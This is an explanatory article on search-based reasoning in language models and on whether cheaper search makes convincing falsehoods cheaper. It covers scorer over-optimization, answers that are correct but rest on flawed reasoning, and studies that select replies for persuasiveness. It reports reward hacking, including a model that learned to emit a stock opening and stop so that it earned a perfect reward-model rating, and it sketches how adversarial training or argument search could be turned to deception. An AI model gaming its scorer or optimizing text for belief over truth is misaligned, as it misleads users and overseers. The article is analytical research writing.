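# Persuasive but incorrect AI-generated content and the falling cost of search-based reasoning

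## What is the concern, and what is search-based reasoning?

Search-based reasoning is a way of getting better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes several full or partial answers to the same question, a second program or rule scores them, and the system continues or returns those with the best scores. Researchers have developed these methods mostly for mathematics and programming, where they raise accuracy but require more computation, and much recent work tries to reduce that computation. Some of the people doing this work have warned that more efficient search may also make it easier to produce falsehoods that readers find convincing.

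*Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, May 2026) gives the plainest version of the warning. It presents a search method that beat older ones on average across four sets of mathematics problems while generating roughly half as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). An appendix on broader impacts says such gains may enable misuse, for example by "accelerating the production of convincing but incorrect outputs" when the verifier, the component that judges correctness, gives imperfect signals. In June, *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that efficiency could make "large-scale misinformation generation" easier. In September, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) said that more efficient reasoning can make automated persuasion easier to scale,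 and that a shortened chain of reasoning may still be wrong or overconfident.

Each of the three papers states its warning in a sentence or two and offers no evidence for it. The experiments measure accuracy and token counts on public test sets, and none of them has people judge the answers. In two of the papers, the warning is about reasoning that takes less compute in general, not search specifically. Xu and colleagues stop a single chain of reasoning early or take a weighted vote among up to 64 finished answers, while Zeng and colleagues train a model to reason more briefly.

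Convention probably explains some of the resemblance. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist with an item on negative social impacts, and disinformation is the first example it lists. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) answers "No" to that item, and its explanation names deceptive content "at lower cost" as a notable omission and encourages "authors" to add a section about it. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking a model's reasoning while it runs, answers "N/A". Under the conference's guidance, a paper on a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks need not point out that the algorithm would help people train deepfake generators faster. A stock sentence in an appendix doesn't settle whether cheaper search is generic in that sense or has a more direct path to convincing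 falsehoods.

### How a model samples an answer

An example of a small problem is working out what a customer pays for an $80 coat after a shop takes 25 per cent off and then adds 10 per cent tax. The answer is $66.

A language model writes its solution one token at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, in which each step depends on the question and on everything written so far:

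p(answer | question) = p(step 1 | question) × p(step 2 | question, step 1) × …

If the model opens with "25 per cent of 80 is 20, leaving 60" in 60 per cent of samples and finishes correctly in half of those, 30 per cent of all samples open this way and reach the correct answer.

Two samples differ because their random draws differ, and an early draw changes the odds of every later one. Once the text contains "25 per cent off and 10 per cent on makes 15 per cent off", the likely ending is $68. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. Tran and colleagues set it to 0.7. At zero the program always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs mostly agree. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all the texts a model could write as a tree, with the question at the root, partial answers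 at the forks and finished answers as the leaves. Search methods differ in where on this tree they use their computation.

### Choosing among finished answers

Here are four hypothetical samples for the coat problem, with invented scores. Each sample is a candidate, and the scorer is whatever ranks them.

| Candidate | Reasoning | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% of 80 is 20, leaving 60; 10% of 60 is 6 | $66 | 0.84 |
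| B | 25% off and 10% on makes 15% off; 15% of 80 is 12 | $68 | 0.91 |
| C | 25% of 80 is 20, leaving 60; 10% of 80 is 8 | $68 | 0.62 |
| D | 80 minus 25 is 55; 10% of 55 is 5.50 | $60.50 | 0.15 |

Best-of-N, the simplest search, samples N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Here N is four, and the user gets candidate B, which is short and tidy but wrong. Candidate B is a convincing error, meaning an incorrect answer that a scorer or a human reader accepts as correct. A majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency, does no better here because two different mistakes lead to $68.

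Generating more samples makes it likelier that at least one is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of N is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.3, that is 76 per cent for four samples and over 99 per cent for sixteen. The scorer then has to pick out a correct answer, and it sometimes fails. Tran and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on their four sets of problems. On average, a single pass solved 44 per cent. Among 32 samples there was at least one correct answer for 67 per cent of problems, but best-of-32 with a trained scorer returned a correct answer for only 53 per cent. So for about one problem in seven, the model generated a correct answer but a wrong one scored higher. On one set of competition problems, the two figures were 90.5 and 65 per cent.

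### Searching over partial answers

Other methods score an answer before the model has finished it. In beam search, the model proposes several first steps, the scorer rates them, and the system keeps a fixed number of the best, extends those and repeats the process. Suppose the model proposes four first steps for the coat problem. The scorer gives 0.85 to the 15-per-cent shortcut, 0.80 to "25 per cent of 80 is 20, leaving 60", 0.40 to "with tax, 80 becomes 88", and 0.10 to "80 minus 25 is 55". With a beam of two, the system keeps the first two. It permanently drops the step to 88, which was sound because 25 per cent off 88 also leaves 66, and uses more computation to extend the shortcut, which leads to the wrong answer of $68.

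Tran and colleagues set out to remove this permanence by keeping earlier partial answers in a pool. One version of their method ranks only a random part of the pool at each round, so the step to 88 can be chosen when the higher-scoring partial answers happen to be left out.

Beam search is one way of exploring a tree, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many others. In Tree-of-Thoughts, for instance, a language model proposes and rates the next steps, and a classical search procedure selects which to follow. The procedure may be beam search, or it may follow one branch until the ratings fall too low and then back up to an earlier fork. On the coat problem, the second kind might follow the shortcut to $68, get a poor rating from the model, and return to the opening that leaves 60.

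Monte Carlo tree search relies less on a single rating of an unfinished step. It repeats a cycle: select a branch, add a new step to it, play the answer out to the end, score the outcome, and pass that score back to every step along the way. A common rule for selecting a branch adds a bonus for neglect to the branch's average score:

average score + c × √(ln(total visits) / visits to this branch)

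Suppose the search has visited the opening that leaves 60 six times, with an average score of 0.7, and the step to 88 once, with a score of 0.5. With c equal to 1, their values are about 1.27 and 1.89, so the search tries the step to 88 next, despite its lower average. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice increasingly depends on the averages.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents these methods as a progression, in which voting adds sampling to step-by-step reasoning, Tree-of-Thoughts adds structured search, and Monte Carlo tree search adds learned guidance. Each method is more complex than the last, but a more complex method does not always perform better. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, with the same model and a budget of 32 candidates, Monte Carlo tree search averaged 47 per cent and plain best-of-N averaged 53 per cent.

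### What does the scoring

A scorer is a proxy for what the user wants, and it can be wrong. A scorer that judges whether an answer is correct is called a verifier. The most dependable verifiers are ordinary programs. For example, a calculator can confirm that 80 × 0.75 × 1.10 is 66, and a test suite can run a piece of code. But a program can often check only part of an answer, so Hariri and colleagues divide a model's output into a component that a program can check and a remainder that it cannot. In the coat example, a program can check the figure but not the sentence explaining why the tax applies to the reduced price.

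When a program can't do the scoring, developers train a model to do it. An outcome reward model rates only the finished answer, and a process reward model rates each step. The ideal score for a partial answer is the total probability of the continuations that end correctly. Suppose the model writing the answer has reached 60, and from there it correctly calculates the tax on 60 seven times in ten and wrongly calculates it on 80 the other three times. The score is then 0.7. The score for the 15-per-cent shortcut is close to zero, because the model would have to notice and retract its own step to end correctly.

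A real process reward model only approximates this. Tran and colleagues explain that developers train such models on yes-or-no labels for steps, often with a stronger model completing the answers, so a step can score high because the stronger model could have reached a correct answer despite it. Noisy labels and unfamiliar problems can make scores too high or too low. General-purpose language models used as judges have other faults, such as favoring longer answers and being sensitive to the order in which answers appear. Hariri and colleagues add that an incomplete verifier can let more wrong answers through as N grows, and that hard selection on an imperfect score can make the chosen answers worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

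### Two routes to harm

In their warning, Tran and colleagues conflate two situations that call for different remedies. They speak of misuse, which suggests someone who means to deceive, but they also make the harm depend on an imperfect verifier, which suggests someone who wanted the truth and did not get it.

On the accidental route, the user wants a correct answer and the search optimizes for correctness as well as it can, but a convincing error scores highest. This happens to the customer who asks about the coat and reads candidate B. Because the flaw is in the scorer, improving the scorer reduces the harm.

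On the deliberate route, someone selects content for its persuasiveness and does not care whether it is true. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to collect an extra two dollars. He has a model write fifty explanations of why the price is $68, tests each on a few readers or on a second model that imitates readers, and keeps the one that most of them accept. He never uses a verifier, so the harm does not come from a verifier failing. A scorer that more accurately predicts what readers will believe makes the harm worse.

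The warnings that participants read in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) made the same distinction, separating a model's "honest mistakes" from its use by someone who has prompted it to persuade or manipulate. Such deliberate use doesn't require search. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites experiments in which models instructed to argue for a position changed people's support for presidential candidates and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories, and it calls this capacity "fundamentally dual-use". If prompting alone can have these effects, the case against cheaper search has to rest on what search adds.

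### What the warning needs

Spelled out, the claim that cheaper search makes convincing falsehoods cheaper, and that this matters, depends on five propositions:

1. Search favours convincing errors. The wrong answers that survive selection are harder to recognise than those a model gives in a single pass.
2. Search can raise persuasion. Choosing among many versions of a message yields one that moves readers further than a first draft does.
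3. People accept the result.
4. Cost was a real limit. Some falsehoods went unwritten, or came out less convincing, because better ones were too expensive.
5. Checks do not catch it, whether they are programs or the reader's own scrutiny.

The accidental route is possible even if the proposition about persuasion is false, and the deliberate route is possible even if the one about errors that slip past a verifier is false. Both routes require people to accept the result and checks to miss it.

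Cheaper search affects deceivers and honest users differently. A lower price matters to a deceiver only if price was holding him back. An honest user will search more, and so get more answers, both right and wrong. In Tran and colleagues' tests with the Qwen model, beam search got 48 of every hundred problems wrong, while their own method got 45 wrong with less than half the tokens. A user who used the saved tokens to attempt twice as many problems would get about 109 right answers instead of 52, but also about 91 wrong ones instead of 48, despite the lower error rate. Whether that user is worse off depends on how many of the 91 he can recognise as wrong.

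The claim about persuasion is also less certain than it looks. Wei and colleagues report that search brings large gains when answers can be reliably checked, but usually only marginal gains in open-ended writing, which has no reliable check. Persuasive prose is a form of open-ended writing. But a deceiver has one advantage over the systems in their survey, because deception requires only a usable measure of what readers believe, not a test of correctness.

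## Why can search choose answers that only look right?

A scorer's rating of an answer combines how good the answer is with how wrong the scorer is about it:

score = true quality + error

Choosing the highest score therefore favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose error happens to be large and positive.

Suppose a right answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one a quality of 0, and the scorer's error follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The language model answers correctly 30 per cent of the time. A user who takes a single sample therefore gets a wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, and those wrong answers score 0 on average. With best-of-16, only about 30 per cent of the returned answers are wrong, but they score about 2 on average, while a typical right answer scores 1. This is because a wrong answer can get the highest of 16 scores only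 if the scorer badly overrates it. With 256 samples, about 12 per cent of the returned answers are wrong, and their average score is above 3.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Search still helps in this example, because wrong answers become rarer as N grows. But a user who reads the score as a measure of confidence will trust the remaining wrong answers more than most of the right ones.

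### When more samples make the answer worse

The error in that example doesn't depend on what an answer contains, but real scorers have systematic weaknesses. If answers that trigger a weakness fill the top of the ranking, a very high score becomes a bad sign and over-optimization begins.

Khalaf and colleagues analyse this by ranking all the answers a model could give by score. Each answer has a percentile u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N returns an answer at percentile u with probability density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the returned answer is

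f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

In an invented example, an answer at score percentile u has quality r(u) = u − u^16. Quality rises with score until about the 83rd percentile, then falls to zero at the very top. The integral gives an expected quality of N/(N+1) − N/(N+16) for N samples, which is 0.44 for one sample, 0.60 for four, 0.44 for sixteen and 0.18 for sixty-four. The average percentile of the returned answer keeps rising as N grows, so someone who watches only the score sees steady progress.

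Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that f either moves in one direction only or has exactly one turning point. It requires true quality to be bounded and non-negative. It also requires a larger N to shift probability towards higher scores in a regular way. The ratio of the larger N's density to the smaller N's must rise with the score, and so must the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with N. Best-of-N meets both density conditions. A corollary derives the shape of f from how quality changes at the two ends of the ranking.

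| Quality at the lowest scores | Quality at the highest scores | Effect of raising N |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Steady decline |

The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but one of its four outcomes is steady improvement. It is also too general as stated. If we add a tiny group of excellent answers at the very top of the invented case, so that r(u) = u − u^16 + u^10,000, all the conditions still hold. Quality now rises with score at both ends, so the corollary predicts steady improvement. But f rises to 0.60 at four samples, drops to about 0.07 at four hundred, and approaches 1 at a million. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once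 as the score rises. Even without that condition, if quality is falling at the very top of the ranking, best-of-N must get worse once N is large enough.

Khalaf and colleagues tested whether real scorers behave this way by training small ones to imitate the preferences of a larger reward model, whose ratings stood in for true quality. They corrupted a quarter of the training labels in some runs, and applied best-of-N to as many as 12,600 responses per prompt. In some runs, the larger model's rating of the chosen response rose and then fell as N increased. The scorers had only 44 million parameters, so the N at which the ratings began to fall is a poor guide to today's systems.

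### Resampling until something passes

Some systems don't rank candidates. A verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the model tries again until one passes. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, which is its false positive rate. If the model is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

0.05(1 − p) / (p + 0.05(1 − p))

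For a model that is right 30 per cent of the time, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.035/0.335, or about 10 per cent. For a model that is right 2 per cent of the time, it is 0.049/0.069, or about 71 per cent. The verifier is equally strict in both cases, but the second model produces 49 wrong answers for every right one.

Sampling more doesn't change either share. Each attempt is independent and has the same odds, and the search stops at the first answer that passes, so a bigger budget only makes it more likely that an answer passes. A user with a mixture of problems fares worse. Suppose the model is right 30 per cent of the time on half of the problems and 2 per cent of the time on the other half.

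| Attempts allowed per problem | Wrong among accepted, easier half | Wrong among accepted, harder half | Wrong among all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 71% | 21% |
| 10 | 10% | 71% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 71% | 41% |

The overall share doubles because the easier problems pass early, and the later attempts go almost entirely to the harder ones.

Two years ago many researchers hoped that repeated sampling would let weak models match strong ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on short programming tasks. The study used each benchmark's brief test suite as the verifier and a much longer suite to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the longer suite more often. Even with unlimited samples, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model,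 because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also saw the share of wrong programs grow with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others. They attributed this to the same sorting of easy and hard tasks. If a faulty program did four times as much harm as a working one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. These models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model given problems it rarely solves. A stricter verifier helps. Reducing the false positive rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 lowers the share of wrong answers on the harder problems above from 71 per cent to about 5, and formal proof checkers can in principle bring it to zero.

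One of the faulty programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the brief test suite contained only whole numbers. A person might still have noticed the fault. On average, the accepted but faulty programs followed conventions for naming, commenting and length slightly less well than the correct ones did, which counts against the idea that errors that pass a verifier must also look right to a reader.

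### Mistakes partway through an answer

The theory of best-of-N covers only the choice among finished answers. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) extend it to partial answers. They call a partial answer viable if it can still lead to the right result, and split the scorer's error into a bounded systematic bias and random noise that follows a bell curve.

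In the simplest search, the system keeps only the top-scoring partial answer at each step. It fails if even one non-viable candidate outscores every viable one. To find a minimum for the probability of this, Joo and Klabjan choose a cutoff and consider the case in which every viable candidate stays below it and at least one non-viable candidate exceeds it. With V viable and W non-viable candidates, the probability of failure is at least

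Φ(a)^V × [1 − Φ(a + g)^W]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, a is the cutoff, and g is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over a non-viable one before noise, in standard deviations of the noise. The inequality holds for every a, so we can choose the a that gives the highest lower bound. With one viable candidate and a lead of two standard deviations, the probability of failure is at least 6.5 per cent against three rivals, 20 per cent against fifteen and 39 per cent against sixty-three. Failure becomes more likely even though the scorer is equally accurate each time, because the largest of sixty-three random errors is usually larger than the largest of three.

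But wider sampling also brings in more viable candidates. Suppose one candidate in fifty is viable, with the same lead of two standard deviations. The search picks a non-viable candidate about 58 per cent of the time from a pool of fifty, but only about 5 per cent of the time from a pool of five thousand, a hundred of them viable. Independent noise is therefore mainly a danger when there are few viable candidates. Wider sampling is less effective against errors that similar candidates share, and Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that their noise model leaves these out.

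Longer solutions also fail more often, because a search can't recover once it has dropped every viable partial answer, and the risk of this compounds with each step. If each step carries a 5 per cent risk, a twenty-step solution fails 64 per cent of the time. With a wider beam, the search fails only if several non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones at the same step, which is less likely but still possible.

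*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a beam search on a mathematics problem in which a process reward model scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct alternative at 0.76. When both steps were rescored several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, the wrong step's scores had a variance of 0.032 and the correct step's 0.001. The paper's search method uses this variance to decide which candidates to score again. In the paper's analysis, averaging enough rescorings makes losses grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. The proof assumes that the reward model is right on average, so it doesn't cover consistent bias.

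In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that guided search beat plain repeated sampling when samples were few but fell behind when they were many. They saw this with two 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of problems, both with scorers that rate steps and with scorers that estimate the final outcome. They attribute it to scorers ranking candidates wrongly and pruning every valid path, especially on difficult and unfamiliar problems.

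### Process reward models under pressure

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a process reward model's rating depends on sound reasoning, first by editing solutions. Rewording a step without changing its mathematics barely changed the ratings of the two models they compared. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered one model's rating by 0.78 on average, but the other's by only 0.15. Both models largely lacked the crude preference for longer or fancier prose that researchers had documented in earlier reward models, but one still missed much of the faulty logic.

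Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model on competition problems, with a process reward model's rating as the only reward. Ratings rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent. To find out why, they reworded the trained model's solutions to a second set of problems. The average rating on these problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and it fell to 0.472 after rewording. They therefore attributed 43 per cent of the gain to style. The other 57 per cent remained after rewording, but it can hardly reflect better mathematics when accuracy was so low.

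The 43 per cent applies to one of the two scorers. With the other, the trained model learned to write a single stock opening and stop, since a text that makes no mathematical claims contains no wrong step. That output received a perfect rating, though it would convince nobody. Training also optimizes more strongly than search, because it can push a model towards text it would almost never have written, while best-of-N can only choose among the samples it gets. The experiment shows that high ratings can be almost completely unrelated to correctness, but it doesn't show that an ordinary search would have as large an effect, or that the results would look right to people.

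### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Search can also return a correct final answer with an argument that doesn't support it. A verifier that checks only the final answer will not detect the bad argument.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions produced by best-of-N, score-weighted voting, a form of beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. They read each solution step by step and marked one with a correct answer as flawed if its reasoning skipped essential steps, broke a rule of logic, miscalculated or misunderstood the problem. In one solution to a competition problem about sets, Llama-3.1-70B described what each of seven steps would calculate, did none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245.

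Accuracy generally rose with N, whether Wang and colleagues counted correct final answers or only fully sound solutions, but the gap between the two measures persisted with every method. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems, and more common in general-purpose models than in models built for mathematics. GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly at finding the flaws, so they could not replace human readers.

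*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, a 2022 study of a 62-billion-parameter model, found flawed reasoning behind about 8 per cent of correct answers on a standard set of competition problems, and behind 30 per cent at the hardest level. It also estimated a rate of 30 per cent for problems on which a majority vote failed but one of 256 samples had the right answer. A model that reaches the right answer only once in hundreds of attempts is more likely to have been lucky than to have reasoned well.

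Stronger models still reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. The gap in Wang and colleagues' tests persisted as N grew, so their results are better evidence that search fails to filter out bad explanations than that it selects for them.

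### Better scorers and more careful selection

Defenders of search can point out that it prevents far more errors than it introduces when the scorer is reasonably good. In Joo and Klabjan's tests, the small model Phi-3.5-mini solved 45.8 per cent of 500 competition problems when it always took the likeliest next token. Best-of-64 raised that to 65.8 per cent, leaving over a third fewer errors, even if each remaining one is somewhat harder to spot. Researchers have proposed ways to keep this benefit while relying less on the scorer's exact ranking.

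One is hedged selection, in which the system sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate instead of the top one. Khalaf and colleagues tune a version that draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the four scored answers to the coat problem, setting λ to 10 returns the correct $66 about 32 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-4 always returned $68. But the system also sometimes passes over the top candidate when it is right.

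Khalaf and colleagues therefore set λ, or N itself, using sample answers whose score and true quality are both known, stopping where further selection no longer helps. In a simulation where the scorer was wrong only about its top 5 per cent of answers, this gave about 10 per cent more true quality than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50. The method requires someone to rate the true quality of the sample answers, and the sample problems must resemble those the system will be used on later.

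Joo and Klabjan's maximin search deals with errors that similar candidates share. Beam search can fill up with near-copies of one overrated idea. Maximin search picks the set of partial answers with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs)

B reflects how wrong the scorer might be. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and each candidate is also paired with itself. If the scorer makes similar errors on similar partial answers, the second term is the most that the scorer could be overrating the whole set by. The method therefore chooses the set with the best worst case.

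Suppose two phrasings of the 15-per-cent shortcut score 0.85 and 0.84, and the sound opening scores 0.80. An ordinary beam search of width two keeps both phrasings. With B at 0.1, the two phrasings together score 1.69 − 0.20 = 1.49 if they count as identical. The higher-scoring phrasing and the sound opening together score 1.65 − 0.14 = 1.51 if they count as unrelated, so the search keeps the sound opening.

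Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improved on ordinary step-by-step beam search by an average of 17 to 35 per cent, for under 0.3 per cent more running time. Those percentages are relative, and they are high in large part because both methods score low on very hard tests. The gain was 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points on the 500 competition problems, and results on grade-school problems ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.8. The largest jump, from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent, came on a set of only 30 problems, so it amounts to about two more solved. Best-of-N did equally well on that set. The advantage of maximin search was clearer when Joo and Klabjan added substantial random noise to the scores, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary beam search by 12.7 per cent and that of maximin search by 1.4 per cent.

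Developers can also improve the scorer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two models against each other. A generator rewrites a correct step. It receives a point if the new step is wrong and the scorer accepts it, nothing if the scorer catches the error, and a penalty if the step is still correct. The scorer receives a point for each correct judgment and loses one for each mistake. As the scorer improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors, and the scorer then trains on those. Half of the scorer's examples are original correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the scorer can still catch earlier kinds of error.

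Language models guided by the resulting scorer solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than those guided by the best earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points more on problems unlike the training data. On problems similar to the training data, an earlier method sometimes did slightly better. Juneja and colleagues drew at most five samples per step, so they did not test how well the scorer works under much heavier selection. They also used an automatic comparison with reference solutions to decide which rewritten steps were wrong, so any mistakes in that comparison affect the scorer's training.

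The procedure also produces a generator trained to write wrong steps that a scorer rates as correct. Juneja and colleagues use this generator only to strengthen the scorer, but someone who wanted to deceive readers could apply the same kind of training, replacing the scorer with a measure of readers' belief.

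## Can search make text more persuasive, and at what cost to accuracy?

A search for persuasive text works like a search for correct answers, except that the scorer predicts how much a text will change a reader's opinion. Training the scorer on human responses requires records of whether readers changed their minds, which are expensive to collect, so many experiments use a second language model as the reader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with people, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. It consisted of three experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 language models.

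Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model, and then rated the statement again. One statement, for example, was that the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to argue for the statement. In the control group, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The experiments used 707 statements, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. There were 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so this represents 42,357 individuals.

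### Picking the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the scorer, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn and had the model predict from the unfinished version how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep it from memorizing its training data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message and whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs up.

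In the later experiments, some participants talked to a model that used this scorer. For each message a participant sent, the model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), the scorer rated them all, and the participant saw only the top-rated one. This is best-of-N repeated at every turn, with the scorer serving as a process reward model. With 12 candidates per turn, the model writes 84 replies in a seven-turn conversation, and the participant reads seven of them.

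The team tried this on two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. Participants were randomly assigned to get selected replies or not, so this is good evidence that search can make a model more persuasive to people.

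Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But in their experiment, only the model that wrote the replies was small. The scorer was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone copying the method would need a scorer of similar quality.

It is also unclear how long the extra 2.32 points last. The team followed up with participants only after the first experiment, which did not use selection. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o retained 3.2 of the initial 8.8 points. People who had read a 200-word message by the same model retained 3.0 of the initial 6.1, so the advantage of conversation over a short text had almost disappeared. The advantage of a selected reply over an ordinary one may fade too.

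### Why the strongest models gained little

Selection did much less for the leading commercial models of the time. In the second experiment, it changed the average effect of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by −0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero. In the third, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and two versions of GPT-4o gained 0.80 points. The weighted average gain across the two experiments was 0.63 points, over a starting effect of 9.8. The estimate from the second experiment is uncertain by almost a point either way, so the two results are compatible.

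Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models, after extensive training by their developers, write more consistent replies and so leave the scorer less to choose from. A formula shows why this would matter. Suppose that the true persuasiveness of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the scorer's ratings have a correlation of ρ with it. Choosing the top-rated of N candidates then improves on a random one by an average of

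gain = ρ × σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the twelve replies are nearly the same, σ is small, and even a perfect scorer can't gain much. Writing more candidates helps only slowly. A thousand would give about twice the gain of twelve, and that assumes the scorer stays equally reliable for extreme candidates, which over-optimization makes doubtful.

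The leading models may also have been close to the limit of how far people could be persuaded. This can't be the whole explanation, because the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personal information and selection had an average effect of 15.9 points.

If the formula is roughly right, a deceiver using a strong model would gain more from varying the candidates than from generating more of them. The scorer in these experiments compared only replies written under the same instructions, yet changing the instructions made a substantial difference by itself. Models told to focus on facts and evidence achieved 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect that selecting among replies written under different instructions would work better than their method, but they didn't test this.

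### Searching over arguments

Tree search is one way to get this variety. GDP-Zero, an early example from 2023, applied Monte Carlo tree search to conversations asking people to donate to charity. A language model proposed the next move, simulated the listener's responses and estimated how well the conversation was going, so the system could look several turns ahead before replying. People who talked to it rated it more persuasive than that year's ChatGPT.

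Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, search over arguments more explicitly. In ordinary tree search, the randomly sampled branches are often alike. In their method, one part of the system first chooses what the next step should do, such as discuss existing bans on single-use plastics by giving an example. The program then starts the step with "For example", and the model must continue from there. A judge model scores the partial arguments, and a beam search keeps the best.

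The new method does make the branches more varied. On creative-writing prompts, at the highest temperature tested, eight responses contained, on average, fewer than three distinct ideas with ordinary tree search and almost five with the new method. Judges also rated the new method's responses higher in quality. Hackenburg and colleagues think the leading models lacked this kind of variety, although they studied different models on a different task.

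Bamberger and colleagues then generated 5,000 arguments and had model judges compare them in pairs. They estimated which sequences of choices made an argument strong, and found that the order of the choices mattered as well as the choices themselves. They used the estimates to pick promising sequences that the search had never tried. Arguments written to these sequences beat arguments from randomly chosen ones in 79 per cent of comparisons, and the top 5 per cent of the original arguments in 68 per cent. The search had thus found general patterns in the judge's verdicts, which a persuader could reuse without repeating the whole search.

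A model made all of those comparisons. As a check, 288 people each compared ten pairs of arguments about banning single-use plastics. The model agreed with the majority 72 per cent of the time, while two individuals agreed with each other only 56 per cent of the time, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. People evidently differ a lot in which arguments they find persuasive, which limits how well any search can find a generally persuasive text. Tailoring the text to the reader may not help much either, since giving models personal information about participants added only 0.43 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

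The 288 people judged which argument was more persuasive, but nobody measured whether the arguments changed their opinions. The check also covered only one topic and one of the three model judges. Because model judges favour longer texts, Bamberger and colleagues compared arguments of almost equal length. Otherwise, a search could raise its score by padding the text. Their system can't look anything up, so it can't check whether a claim in a winning argument is invented. They warn that someone could use it to find the argument "most likely to sway behavioral outcomes", including by testing arguments on a simulated audience.

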